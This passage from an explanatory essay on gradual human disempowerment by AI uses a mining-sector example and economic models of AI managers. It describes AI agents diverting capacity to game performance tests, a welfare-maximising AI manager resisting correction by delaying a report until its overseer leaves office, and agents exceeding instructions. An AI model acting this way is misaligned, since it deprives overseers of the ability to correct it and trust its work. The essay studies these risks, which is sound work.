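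Defenders of the story reply that boards could give up control for sensible reasons. Suppose an AI chief executive meets its board every week, while a rival company has stopped holding such meetings. Waiting for meetings loses the company deals, so the board starts meeting once a quarter and then once a year, even though the AI warns that it will misjudge the board's wishes more often. Every board would prefer that all companies keep their frequent meetings, but a board that keeps them alone loses deals to its rivals. Small departures from the board's wishes also add up. If an AI acts as its board would wish 99.9% of the time, and each decision is independent, it has only about a 37% chance of making 1,000 decisions in a row without a departure.

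This reply shows how people could gradually lose control without any AI turning against its owner. It is less convincing about why nobody would stop the process, because companies do accept costly rules when a government makes their rivals accept them too. Critch and Russell point to the regulation of food and drugs in the United States as a model. Agreement between countries would be harder to reach. A government that reviewed every closure for six months might lose investment to a neighbour whose AI manager took a week to decide.

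### Whether prices would restrain AI agents

Competition could also discipline AI, since resources that an AI agent wastes cost its owner money. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, built a model of this in late 2026. In Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each company gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent diverts part of it, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the real work. It chooses b to maximise

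J = m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the company's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and f is the score from the unauthorised task, which the agent values and the owner does not. X is the total capacity that all companies' agents divert to such tasks. As X rises, a disaster that hits everyone becomes more likely, and m, the share of profit that people can expect to keep, falls.

Prices limit diversion. When agents divert more, less useful AI is left, so companies want fewer workers at the old wage and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. But the disaster would destroy profits without affecting the agents' scores. As it becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agents compared with cheating, and they divert more.

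Either effect can be stronger. With one set of invented figures, Pinter finds three possible outcomes, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The chance of disaster is about 14% in the best outcome and 99% in the worst. The companies and the agents' goals are identical in all three, and only the expected amount of diversion differs. When Pinter asked leading AI models for more plausible figures, their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is mildly reassuring, though an AI's guess about how much AIs would cheat is weak evidence.

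The owners in the model keep their formal authority but can't reverse what an agent has already done. They can pay for more checking, but if every company does this, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Moving some money from computing capacity to checking can still leave people better off.

One extension puts many companies' agents under a common controller, which is closer to an AI manager. The controller takes into account that diversion lowers its companies' wage bill but raises the risk of disaster. Putting more companies under it can increase or reduce diversion, so a government could not rely on the market to keep its AI manager under control.

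### Why the second closure is harder to fight

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence an economy partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because the economy depends on them. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI replaced most workers, people would lose much of the influence that came from this dependence. Elections and oversight boards could continue but have little effect on decisions.

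Their argument is about humanity as a whole, but it also applies to a single sector. While the mine is open, the miners can strike and leave power stations short of coal. Their union can also hire an economist to challenge the AI manager's forecast. If each of the 10,000 miners pays €200 a year in dues, the union has €2 million to spend. After the mine closes, the miners can no longer disrupt the coal supply by striking, and the union loses most of its dues. The miners can still vote, but nobody is paid to organise them as a group.

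Now suppose the AI manager proposes to close the railway that carried the coal. The railway has lost its main customer, so closing it scores better on the same formula than it would have a year earlier. Its workers have also lost their strongest ally, so the coordinator hears fewer objections and may take this as a sign that the plan is good.

Something similar could happen to her own government. States funded by oil revenue need little tax from their citizens and are often less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI profits, since it would lose little by ignoring people whose work it no longer needed.

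A sector does not always lose political influence as it shrinks. Farming employs about 4% of workers in the European Union, yet farm policy takes about a third of the EU's budget. Small groups with a lot at stake can organise well. But European farmers still own land and produce food, while miners have much less to bargain with once their mine closes. The best time for workers to seek a settlement is probably before their industry shuts down, and Germany's coal workers got theirs while the power stations were still running.

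### Why a welfare maximiser might resist correction

So far the AI manager has not tried to keep its power, but a system that maximises welfare could have a reason to. Suppose it weights everyone equally and expects the mine's closure to add 10,000 points a year. A coordinator wants to raise the miners' weight to 1.5, which would keep the mine open. By the manager's current formula, that change would lower the total by 10,000 points a year, and the loss would grow with every later closure that the new weight prevented. The manager can therefore expect a higher total if it prevents the change, for instance by delaying a report until the coordinator's term ends. It doesn't need to fear being switched off or to want power for its own sake. Asimov's Machines, if Susan Calvin was right, reasoned in much this way when they secretly harmed their opponents.

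In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues suggested a response to this problem, which was to build AI systems that are uncertain about their own goal and treat human decisions as evidence about it. Suppose the manager estimates a 60% chance that closing the mine would gain 10,000 points by the correct weights, and a 40% chance that it would lose 10,000. If it goes ahead, its expected gain is 2,000 points. If it asks a coordinator who always knows the right answer, the mine closes only if that is the right choice, so the expected gain is 6,000. The manager does better by letting her decide, so it has no reason to disable her veto.

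When the stakes are equal on both sides, an AI manager that maximises welfare gains by asking its human coordinator only if she is more likely to be right than it is. If it were 60% confident in a decision, it would defer to a coordinator who was right 70% of the time. After years of data it might be 95% confident, and then it would ignore her. The manager would therefore become harder to correct as it learned more, while its coordinators might be losing their skills.

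Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that this kind of deference can also fail if designers give the system the wrong assumptions about what people might want. If the manager's builders had ruled out any weight on the miners above 4/3, it would treat the coordinator's insistence on 1.5 as a mistake. Deference also helps little if everything she knows about the mine comes from the manager's reports. Companies do not generally build today's AI models to track uncertainty about a goal in this way. Several AI agents exceeded their instructions in 2026, although none was managing an economy.

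### Whether institutions would take their powers back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* for imagining a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that in these accounts each change only reinforces the next, while in reality people also push back by forming movements and react badly when they feel someone is taking away their freedom. He borrows a comparison from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

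Some evidence supports his view. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. In August 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator set grades with an algorithm that lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government dropped the algorithm within four days.

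Change may also be slow enough for institutions to adapt. American factories took about forty years after the first power stations opened to reorganise around electric motors. If ministries adopted AI managers at that pace, they could learn from one another's mistakes and keep training people to do the work.

However, the exam case was unusually easy because all five conditions for control held. Students could see that their grades were lower than their teachers had proposed, and the teachers' grades were a ready alternative. The minister had the authority to switch to them while there was still time, and the main drawback was a year of generous marks. If an AI manager had run an industry for a decade, its coordinators might have no comparable alternative to switch to.

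Governments sometimes adopt new systems quickly. Robodebt went from a minister's approval to a national rollout in nineteen months, and stopping it took more than three years after that. Jedlička does not promise a smooth recovery. His list of social forces includes lock-in, where early choices become too hard to undo, and he expects that AI could bring serious conflict. Australia could at least refund the debts after ending the scheme, but a coordinator who regained control three years after the mine had closed and flooded could only influence what happened to the next mine.
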